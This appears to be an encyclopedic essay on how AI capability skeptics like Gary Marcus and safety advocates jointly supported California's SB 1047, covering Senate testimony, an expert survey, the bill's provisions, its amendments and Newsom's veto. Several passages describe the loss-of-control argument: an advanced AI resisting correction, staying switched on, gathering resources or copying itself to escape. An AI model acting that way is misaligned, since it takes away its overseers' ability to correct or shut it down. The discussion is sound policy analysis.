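# Capability skeptics and AI safety advocates as allies in regulatory fights

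## Doubting what AI can do and fearing what it may do

Two groups that disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly asked governments for the same laws. One group thinks companies oversell what their AI systems can do, while the other fears that AI could kill on a massive scale or end human control over the future. In 2024, members of both groups backed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Similar alliances have since formed in other fights over AI law, though some well-known critics of AI hype have opposed bills that others supported.

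A capability skeptic thinks that current AI methods are less able or less reliable than their makers say, or that they will not lead soon to human-level AI. This skepticism is usually about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A safety advocate campaigns for rules on advanced AI mainly out of fear of catastrophe or extinction. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass deaths or very large economic damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A danger skeptic doubts that AI poses either risk, whatever they think of its abilities.

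### Four combinations

How capable AI is and how dangerous it is are separate questions. A badly wired heater may be useless at heating and still burn the house down. The answers to the two questions combine into four positions, and some people hold each one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects AI to be both very capable and very dangerous. In written testimony to the US Senate, he described a decade of work on how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at effectively zero.

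Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer in 2023, loosely represents those who think AI is capable and not especially dangerous. In the transcript of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that year, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), she calls AI "a transformative technology, certainly", but also "just a tool", and says that the systems of the day are "within our control". When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, she proposed disclosure of training data and rules on particular uses.

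The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known person who both doubts that LLMs are nearly as good as their makers say and thinks they are dangerous.

People in this debate often ask each other for their p(doom), meaning their estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. The number reflects how much someone fears future AI, but not what they think of today's chatbots. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to arrive at such a number. Each one combines a person's views on timing, technical difficulty and how well governments will cope.

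A survey of AI experts gives some idea of how common Marcus's combination of views is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does better science and engineering research than the best human scientists, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

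If 27% endorsed the claim about existing methods, 73% did not. Since 73% and 77% add up to 150%, at least half the sample must have thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk without endorsing the view that current methods lead to AGI. (This assumes that the same people answered both questions, and it counts the undecided as not endorsing.) Marcus is therefore not alone in his position. But the 77% are not a bloc of safety advocates. It is easy to agree that researchers "should be concerned", and 43% of the sample also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. By the same arithmetic, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

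Field interprets the data as showing two clusters of experts. Some see AI as a "controllable tool" that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they think the talk of catastrophe is overdone. Others see it as an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop drives toward self-preservation once it is advanced enough. The clusters divide over danger. The statement about existing methods was not among those that correlated most strongly with the rest, as one would expect if capability is a separate question. But about 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and that answer did correlate closely with the others. So although capability and danger are logically separate questions, people's views on them are partly connected.

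Field suggests that much skepticism about danger comes from not knowing the literature. Only 21% of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would all pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who find a worry silly don't read up on it. The sample is also small and self-selected, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship program in which Field did the work. Field warns that AI is changing so fast that survey results can be out of date within a few years. This probably applies most to the 27% figure.

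### Marcus at the Senate

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and has founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought. For about a decade he wrote mostly about the technical failings of neural networks. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Marcus had predicted that such systems would make things up, but not that Microsoft would leave a visibly faulty product on the market. He largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy. Within weeks he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and by the autumn of 2026 he was asking for a recall of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

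Marcus made his most prominent early appearance on May 16, 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Montgomery and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Asked which existing government body could handle AI, he said the country probably needed a new one at Cabinet level, because "the number of risks is large". He had already listed several, starting with chatbots that would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, for use against elections and markets. He said one chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article, and an LLM seemed to have played a part in a man's suicide. He also warned about Auto-GPT, which outsiders had built within weeks of a new OpenAI release. It let a language model use the internet and write code, and he said nobody had checked how that would affect computer security.

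Many of these involve the same flaw, which Marcus called the "inherent unreliability" of current systems. The list does not include superintelligence. Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close and suggested offhand that it might be fifty years away. Near the end he said that the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He did not think the world faced that risk yet, but he wanted someone to plan for it.

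More than a year later, Marcus recalled his testimony in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (August 2024). He wrote that "There is not one risk but many", because people can apply the new techniques in a great many ways that nobody yet understands well. This matters for coalition politics because someone with many worries can find something to like in a wide variety of bills, including bills written mainly to address a different worry.

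The remedies he proposed in 2023 were broad in this way. In follow-up written answers that June, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for a national AI agency and a review of large-scale releases modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines. He wanted audits after release, and licenses and watermarks for AI systems so that courts could trace liability. He said companies should be held responsible even for harms they cause indirectly, for instance when criminals use their tools to run armies of bots. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. These measures would make sense even if AI never got much better than it was that summer, and a safety advocate could also have endorsed nearly all of them.

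### Two routes to one rule

Marcus's case for these rules might be called the unreliability argument. AI systems make mistakes that their makers can neither predict nor fully explain. Companies under commercial pressure release the systems anyway, to a hundred million people at a time, and customers use them for medical advice and connect them to bank accounts and the open internet. The harm grows with the power people give these systems, even if the systems get no smarter. One respondent to Field's survey made the same argument, writing that neural techniques would never produce AGI but that people could certainly deploy them where they don't belong, for example in direct control of a vehicle.

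Safety advocates usually start from a loss-of-control argument. If developers build a system better than people at planning and research, it will have a reason to resist correction, because whatever its goal, it will get further by staying in operation and gathering resources. Resistance from a weak system would be a nuisance, but a strong system could succeed. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and on this view nobody has yet solved it well enough to make a system that can outwit its overseers safe.

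Witnesses at the May 2023 hearing made both arguments, minutes apart, in support of the same policy. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should license powerful AI tools and be able to revoke the licenses. Altman said yes and Marcus said "Absolutely", while Montgomery opposed a new agency. A little later, Senator Mazie Hirono pressed the two supporters on what the license was for. Altman replied that it was for the approach to AGI, which he wanted the government to treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies, and not for what models could do at the time. Marcus talked about Auto-GPT, which already existed, and said its makers should have to satisfy outside experts about cybersecurity before releasing it. Altman was not a safety campaigner, and his company stood to receive the first license, but he gave the same reason for licensing as safety advocates did.

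The two arguments do differ on details, including when a rule should apply. If the problem is unreliability, the natural time is at mass release, and Marcus proposed holding back deployment until there was a good safety case while letting research continue. If the problem is loss of control, release may be too late. One test Altman suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which one would want to know while the model was still in the laboratory. Progress also affects the two concerns differently. An upgrade that makes a system err less often should reassure someone who fears unreliability, at least until customers respond by trusting it with more. The same upgrade may worry someone who fears loss of control, because that person's original concern was a system that reliably carries out long plans.

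### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

Lawyers call a bargain of this sort an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a result and some narrow reasons for it while still disagreeing about the deeper principle. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, used the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) to explain how courts manage in a divided society. When judges cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein had given everyday examples in his Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). People can vote for the same statute protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems need the species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Strict liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it without proof of fault,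 attracts economists who like its efficiency and philosophers who think it protects basic rights.

People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about particulars. Almost everybody accepts that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that constitutions are written this way, with phrases like "freedom of speech" that each side interprets for itself. Many regulatory statutes are too. Legislators agree that safety measures must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave officials who weren't part of the bargain to work out what that means. Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particulars. Two people may accept a 60 mph speed limit, and accept that Jones broke it, without sharing a theory of punishment. In an AI bill, a requirement to publish a safety plan is a particular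 that a capability skeptic and a safety advocate can both check. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions against catastrophe may only postpone their quarrel until a court has to decide what was reasonable.

The analogy with courts is limited, because campaigners are free to walk away, whereas judges have to decide the case in front of them and will be sitting together again next week.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were writing about a slightly different pair of camps, researchers who worked on near-term harms such as biased algorithms and those who worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They thought the feud was reducing both sides' influence. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, where a public dispute in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of the field.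 Their model was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete policy goals, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for an agreement that leaves theory aside. The underlying disagreement has to be intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because there is no time to argue it through, and both sides have to want the same urgent practical problem dealt with. They suggested looking for such agreements in several areas, including the military use of AI, disinformation, and norms about publishing research that others could misuse. They also argued that needing support from both sides might improve a policy. If it has to satisfy both people who expect great advances in AI and people who don't, it cannot depend on those advances happening, and it should not become obsolete if they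 do.

There is a little evidence on the first condition. Field had his respondents read one of four texts, three warnings about powerful technology and an ordinary magazine article as a control, and then rate the nine statements again. Opinions barely moved, and no text did significantly better than the others. One short reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, but the result fits a dispute that argument alone will not end soon. One reason is that the two sides interpret the same evidence differently. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of present-day systems are small-scale previews of what will go wrong with advanced ones, or whether that is an unwarranted leap. For example, one observer may see a chatbot that lies to its user as an unreliable product, while another sees an early case of misalignment.

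Stix and Maas expect such agreements to fail in three ways. Because nobody has examined where the shared ground ends, a change in AI or in its effects on society can suddenly break the agreement over a question neither side foresaw. Agreeing too early can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another policy, which is why they call such agreements a stopgap. Finally, the two sides may agree only on wording that commits nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", rather than on an actual policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

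The 2023 hearing is a fair example of that last failure. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, proposed transparency, accountability and limits on use as starting principles, and all three witnesses agreed. Marcus added that everyone already wanted transparency but nobody was enforcing it. By August 2024 Marcus was complaining that Altman had told the senators he favored regulation while his team worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

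### A worked example

A small calculation, using only invented figures, helps show why the two groups can agree on one law and disagree on the next.

Suppose a rule on disclosure and liability costs society 1 unit. The skeptic sees a 20% chance that unreliable AI does 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 20, and thinks the rule would cut that loss by a tenth, saving 2. The advocate sees a 10% chance of a disaster worth 10,000 units, an expected loss of 1,000, and thinks the rule would cut that loss by only a hundredth, which still saves 10. Both expect the rule to save more than it costs, so both support it. Now suppose someone proposes a permanent ban on advanced AI, which costs 50 and removes 90% of either risk.

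| Measure (invented figures) | Cost | Saving as the skeptic sees it | Saving as the advocate sees it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and liability rule | 1 | 2 | 10 | Both support it |
| Permanent ban | 50 | 18 | 900 | Only the advocate supports it |

The skeptic and the advocate reach the first agreement despite differing on which harms they expect, how probable those harms are and how well the rule works. The skeptic thinks the smaller harm is the more likely one. If amendments or compliance work raise the rule's cost above 2 units, the skeptic will stop supporting it, but the advocate will not. The skeptic will also oppose any measure that costs more than 20, even one that removes the whole risk, because 20 is all the skeptic expects to lose. The advocate would accept a cost of up to 1,000 for such a measure. Once the modest rule is law, the advocate still faces an expected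 loss of 990 and so has strong reason to seek further regulation.

People can change their minds about a ban without accepting the other side's theory. If a skeptic keeps the probability of harm at 20% but raises the feared harm from 100 to 280 units, the expected loss reaches about 56 units, beyond which the skeptic finds the ban worthwhile. Someone who still thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could raise their estimate of the harm this much after watching careless companies give faulty systems more power.

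The example assumes that both people expect the same losses from a ban, but in practice they often won't. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype should expect to lose little by banning it. If the skeptic puts the loss from a ban at 15 instead of 50, the benefit of 18 outweighs it and the coalition holds after all. An advocate who expects AI to cure diseases would lose more from a ban, though with these numbers not nearly enough to change their support for it. Treating extinction as a loss of 10,000 units is also a simplification, since many people would refuse to put it on the same scale as a market crash.

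The calculation also leaves out distrust. The skeptic may suspect that a modest rule is a step toward the ban, and the advocate may suspect that the skeptic will leave the alliance as soon as it becomes inconvenient. On these figures, both would be right. The calculation also omits what a law implies about the technology. A reader commenting on Marcus's post in favor of SB 1047 objected that the bill would give "government certification to the hype" by treating language models as powerful enough to cause catastrophes. A capability skeptic would count that as a harm, because he or she set out to fight hype. If that harm is greater than 1 unit, the skeptic should oppose even the disclosure rule.

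## What SB 1047 would have required and who supported it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover language models larger than any then in use. That June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, estimated that a model would need roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing one to qualify. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, could cause the sort of disaster Wiener wanted to prevent. It also conceded that models above the threshold might turn out "completely harmless". The bill therefore did not endorse the hype about existing models, but a capability skeptic could still object to its premise that danger would arrive with the next increase in size.

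### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on extra data) would have been responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but it could have adjusted the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

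The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as four kinds of harm that a covered model caused or "materially enabled". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The third was mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision, if its conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence when committed by a person. The fourth was any other harm of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

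The clause on unsupervised models fits both the unreliability argument and the loss-of-control argument. It would cover a superhuman system that escaped its developer and killed people. It would also cover an expensive but mediocre agent running a chemical plant, if it poisoned the neighborhood through what would be criminal negligence in a human operator. But the bill's high thresholds excluded most of the harms Marcus had listed for the Senate in 2023, such as a chatbot falsely accusing a law professor of harassment or playing a part in one man's suicide.

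### What developers would have had to do

The first duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated and well-funded hackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy or modified version the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

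SB 1047 would have required the company to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for the risk of critical harm, which safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company would also have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish a redacted copy. The attorney general could have requested the full version.

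More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it inside the company. The bill suited both camps' ideas of when a rule should apply because it imposed duties both before training and before release.

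The bill would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The developer would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These were events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including the theft of a model and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

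SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have let employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers go to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to think their company was violating the bill's requirements. They could also have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even one too small for the bill's other provisions and even if their employer had broken no law. The company could not have silenced them by contract or retaliated against them, and it would have had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

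The bill would not have required developers to get a license, and as the Assembly committee pointed out, it set up nothing like the approval agency that Marcus and Altman had endorsed in 2023. The attorney general would have enforced it in civil court, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the developer compared with its competitors. Sunstein found similarly open wording in many regulatory statutes.

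### What changed in August

Legislators passed these terms at the end of August 2024. Wiener had amended the bill heavily that month, after months of complaints from AI companies and developers of open-source models. The final text is weaker than the July 3 version in several places and stricter in a few.

| Provision | July 3 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model will not pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
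| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the attorney general |
| Fines for breaking safety duties | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations from 2026 that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only if a model has caused harm or poses an imminent threat | No such condition in the bill |
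| Safety protocol | Goes to the new division | Developer also publishes a redacted copy |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No commercial or public use | No internal use either, beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the changes. "Reasonable care" is the most common standard in existing liability law, and it requires a developer to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The earlier wording put more weight on the result, although the July version specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. Dropping the perjury clause did not make it lawful to lie, because California already had rules about filing false documents with public agencies.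 The amendments removed the new division but gave its most important work to the existing agency, including the power to adjust the threshold for operations. They also enlarged the board above it, adding seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

The final text removed the attorney general's power to fine a developer for a safety violation that had neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order the developer to stop. The July version had allowed fines for any violation but injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a bar that is "high but reachable". A lawsuit before any catastrophe therefore remained possible, though a careless company had less to lose from one. Some press coverage overstated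 the change. *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and with Newsom, since the state faced a huge budget deficit. The changes also won over part of the industry. The AI company Anthropic, which had refused in July to support the bill without amendments, later called it good on balance.

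### The supporters and their reasons

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were the bill's official sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it with Wiener. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they listed the coalition they had assembled. The three groups brought different concerns to it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has the clearest link to fears of extinction. It is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Calvin told KQED that worrying about biological weapons, or about hackers and foreign states taking down critical infrastructure, was enough reason to support the bill, even for people who found "AI-terminator" scenarios implausible.

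Encode Justice, a youth organization, also warned about biological weapons, attacks on the power grid, and young people having to live with damage caused by others. Economic Security California Action focused more on corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Wiener's office, that it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power". The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which could not go ahead until legislators funded it. Olle's group gave the cluster and the safety rules equal prominence in the subheading of its own press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Someone who wants to loosen a few companies' hold on computing power can support that part of the bill however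 capable AI turns out to be.

The sponsors kept extinction out of their public case for the bill. The word does not appear in the bill or in the joint statement they issued on the day of the veto, which refers to "catastrophic harm". The Assembly committee brought it up, describing the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee took that phrase from a June 2024 open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, who also warned about inequality and misinformation.

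Scientists who do fear extinction were prominent among the supporters. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote an open letter in favor of the bill with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Bengio and Hinton had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Russell had told the Senate about the problem of keeping power over machines more powerful than people. In the letter, which KQED quoted, the four called the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. That argument depends on how large one thinks the risks are, so it would carry less weight with a capability skeptic than Calvin's did. Hinton also said more generally, in the release from Wiener's office, that AI needed "legislation with real teeth", which is somewhat at odds with calling the bill "light-touch".

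More than 120 employees of leading AI companies, who had a direct stake in the bill's whistleblower rules, also supported it. According to the June letter, AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and their own governance would not be enough to change this. Elon Musk also praised the bill, although his company xAI would have had to obey it for any model above the threshold. He had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, in which the signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". This suggests that he was among those who feared losing control, whatever other motives he had.

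The parents' groups argued more like product-safety campaigners. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, compared AI with social media and gun violence, where parents were "always playing catch up" with harm that others had caused. It wanted companies to test large models before release and to be held responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions. Its letter to Newsom cited "many experts" on "large-scale risks to society", but it did not mention extinction or take a position on how capable the models would become.

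Actors and unions supported SB 1047 although it had no rules on layoffs, wages or the use of performers' likenesses. For workers, it mainly offered whistleblower protection, along with places for labor representatives on the body that would plan CalCompute. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, another women's group, had each written to the governor. Newsom had by then signed two separate bills on digital replicas of performers. Hollywood artists thanked him for those in their own letter, which The Verge also covered, and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists", but about "protecting everyone". Unions of service workers, grocery workers and ironworkers also backed the bill. They may have seen it mainly as a way to hold large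 technology companies accountable.

Few of these supporters were, strictly speaking, capability skeptics. The parents, actors and ironworkers had not campaigned on whether language models lead to human-level AI, and they could support the bill without settling that question. Marcus was unusual among the supporters because he had taken a firm position on it.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024. Over the summer, most of the AI industry and eight Democratic members of Congress from California came out against it. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, according to *SB 1047* (2024) by the legislative tracker Plural Policy. The Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

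In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and noted that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks".

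Wiener replied in the sponsors' joint statement that the governor was faulting the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the advice while he could still amend the bill. Newsom's point about small models had some merit, since the $100 million floor would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model no matter how the agency set the other threshold. But lowering the floor would have applied the bill to the smaller companies that Wiener had spent the summer reassuring.

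Newsom's other objection, that the bill's requirements did not depend on how people used a model, is similar to the unreliability argument. A capability skeptic could have agreed with all of that passage, but Marcus still wanted the bill signed.

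## Why Gary Marcus supported SB 1047

Marcus defended SB 1047 in two pieces for his newsletter in August 2024. The first was an open letter to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the bill in *Fortune* a few days earlier. He wrote the second just after Wiener's amendments of August 15. He said the amendments had broken his heart, but he argued that even a weakened bill should become law. Most of his reasons concern how AI companies behave, and very few depend on how capable their products are.

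### Liability, precedent and distrust

Marcus hoped that fear of the law would make companies more careful, even if no court ever penalized one. He had discussed this with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, who thought that tort law probably already applied to AI developers "just like everyone else" and that the bill mostly clarified this. Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongly cause, but it cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. Marcus also liked the idea that courts would examine a company's safety protocol and internal investigations. He wanted to avoid another Ford Pinto, the 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision.

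The deterrent would have been stronger than the fines alone. The final text from the California Legislature would also have let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, and barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers. Suppose a company sees a 1% chance that its model will do $500 million of damage for which a court would hold it liable. Its expected loss is $5 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. The threat works less well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Marcus feared that companies worth trillions might "make mincemeat" of the reasonable-care standard, or gamble and let their lawyers deal with the consequences, but he seems to have thought a weak deterrent was better than none.

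Marcus called the bill's whistleblower rules critical and cited the experience of former OpenAI employees. These rules are useful to anyone who distrusts a company's account of its own product. Outsiders can catch a chatbot making a mistake, but they usually need an insider to tell them that the company ran a safety test and ignored the result.

Marcus also wanted the bill to set a precedent. He predicted that once it passed, innovation would continue, no major company would leave California, and regulating AI would come to seem ordinary. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped them much, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, as Lovely (2024) points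 out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*.

Marcus said his most important reason for supporting SB 1047 was that, if it failed, people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins" and stop trying, and later state and federal bills would suffer. After the veto, he told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that the bill's value had been mainly symbolic. He thought Newsom had signaled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos, and probably nobody's going to make them fix it".

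The arguments from precedent and morale support almost any AI law, including a useless one. They would apply to SB 1047 even if no model it covered could hurt anybody. To show that this bill was worth having, Marcus needed the deterrence argument and the more detailed defense in his letter to Li.

Marcus expressed distrust of the industry in both pieces. He wrote that the tech world spoke "out of two sides of its mouth", asking for rules in public and fighting them in private. Lovely gives some support for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, and Google and Meta also opposed it under their own names. Marcus complained that many of the opponents' arguments misrepresented the bill, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes an example. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, promoted the idea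 that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But the perjury clause in the bill at the time would have applied only to people who willfully stated something they knew to be false.

Still, a company can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular bill. OpenAI argued that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government, and Marcus partly agreed. In the same essay, he asked for federal legislation and warned that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" could stifle AI development, but unlike OpenAI, he was willing to start with a state law.

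None of these reasons requires superintelligence to be near. The deterrence argument assumes that a covered model could contribute to a critical harm, but the others are about companies and politics. Marcus mentioned that the heads of companies like Anthropic said AI might kill everyone within a few years, but he did so to accuse them of inconsistency, since they were building it as fast as they could. He did not endorse the forecast.

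### What he disliked about the bill

Marcus quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what the August amendments had removed, and commented, "None of that is to the good." He concluded that the bill had become a tool for holding companies liable after something terrible had happened. That conclusion goes a little too far, since injunctions remained possible, but the amendments did remove early fines.

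Marcus had particular reason to regret the loss of the new oversight division, which Wiener had just taken out of SB 1047, because it was a small state version of the federal agency he wanted. In the interview *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* that September, Hendrix (2024) asked him why he had written in his new book that a permanent, well-staffed agency was the single best thing Congress could create. Marcus replied that AI changed too fast for legislators to write a law for each new model. Nobody expects senators to study the trial data when a drug like Wegovy comes out, he said, because the FDA employs people who understand medicine. He did not expect Congress to act on this soon.

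His other main complaint was that the bill was too narrow, because it dealt with catastrophes and did little about bias, disinformation, defamation, privacy, jobs, copyright or the environment. He quoted Lofgren with approval on this point, although she opposed the bill and he found other parts of her letter "problematic". She had written that it "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting demonstrable harms. Wiener replied to her that SB 1047 was one of many AI bills before the legislature, and that he had supported several of the others. Marcus accepted this but worried that legislators would pass the bill and decide they had done enough about AI. He wanted them to pass it and then keep legislating. Newsom soon gave a similar worry, about a false sense of security, as a reason for his veto.

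Marcus told Hendrix that he had tried to keep his list of recommended policies short but ended up with about eleven. They included openness about training data, testing of risks and benefits before wide release, and public funding for research on other kinds of AI. He agreed that such measures would both limit harm and push the field away from LLMs toward systems that can reason and check facts. Safety advocates might not share this second aim, since many of them fear AI that reasons better. Marcus did not use this aim as an argument for SB 1047, and the bill would probably have done little to advance it.

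### The exchange with Fei-Fei Li

Li wrote that SB 1047 would most harm public institutions, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the tech giants. Her article appeared on August 6, 2024, so she and Marcus were both arguing about the bill as it stood before the August amendments.

Li (2024) first argued, in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable along with anyone who misused the model, even though no developer can predict every use. Marcus replied that developers would not have to predict every use, because the bill required only reasonable, not perfect, safeguards against a few kinds of critical harm. He added that companies had already voluntarily promised much of this at the White House and in Seoul.

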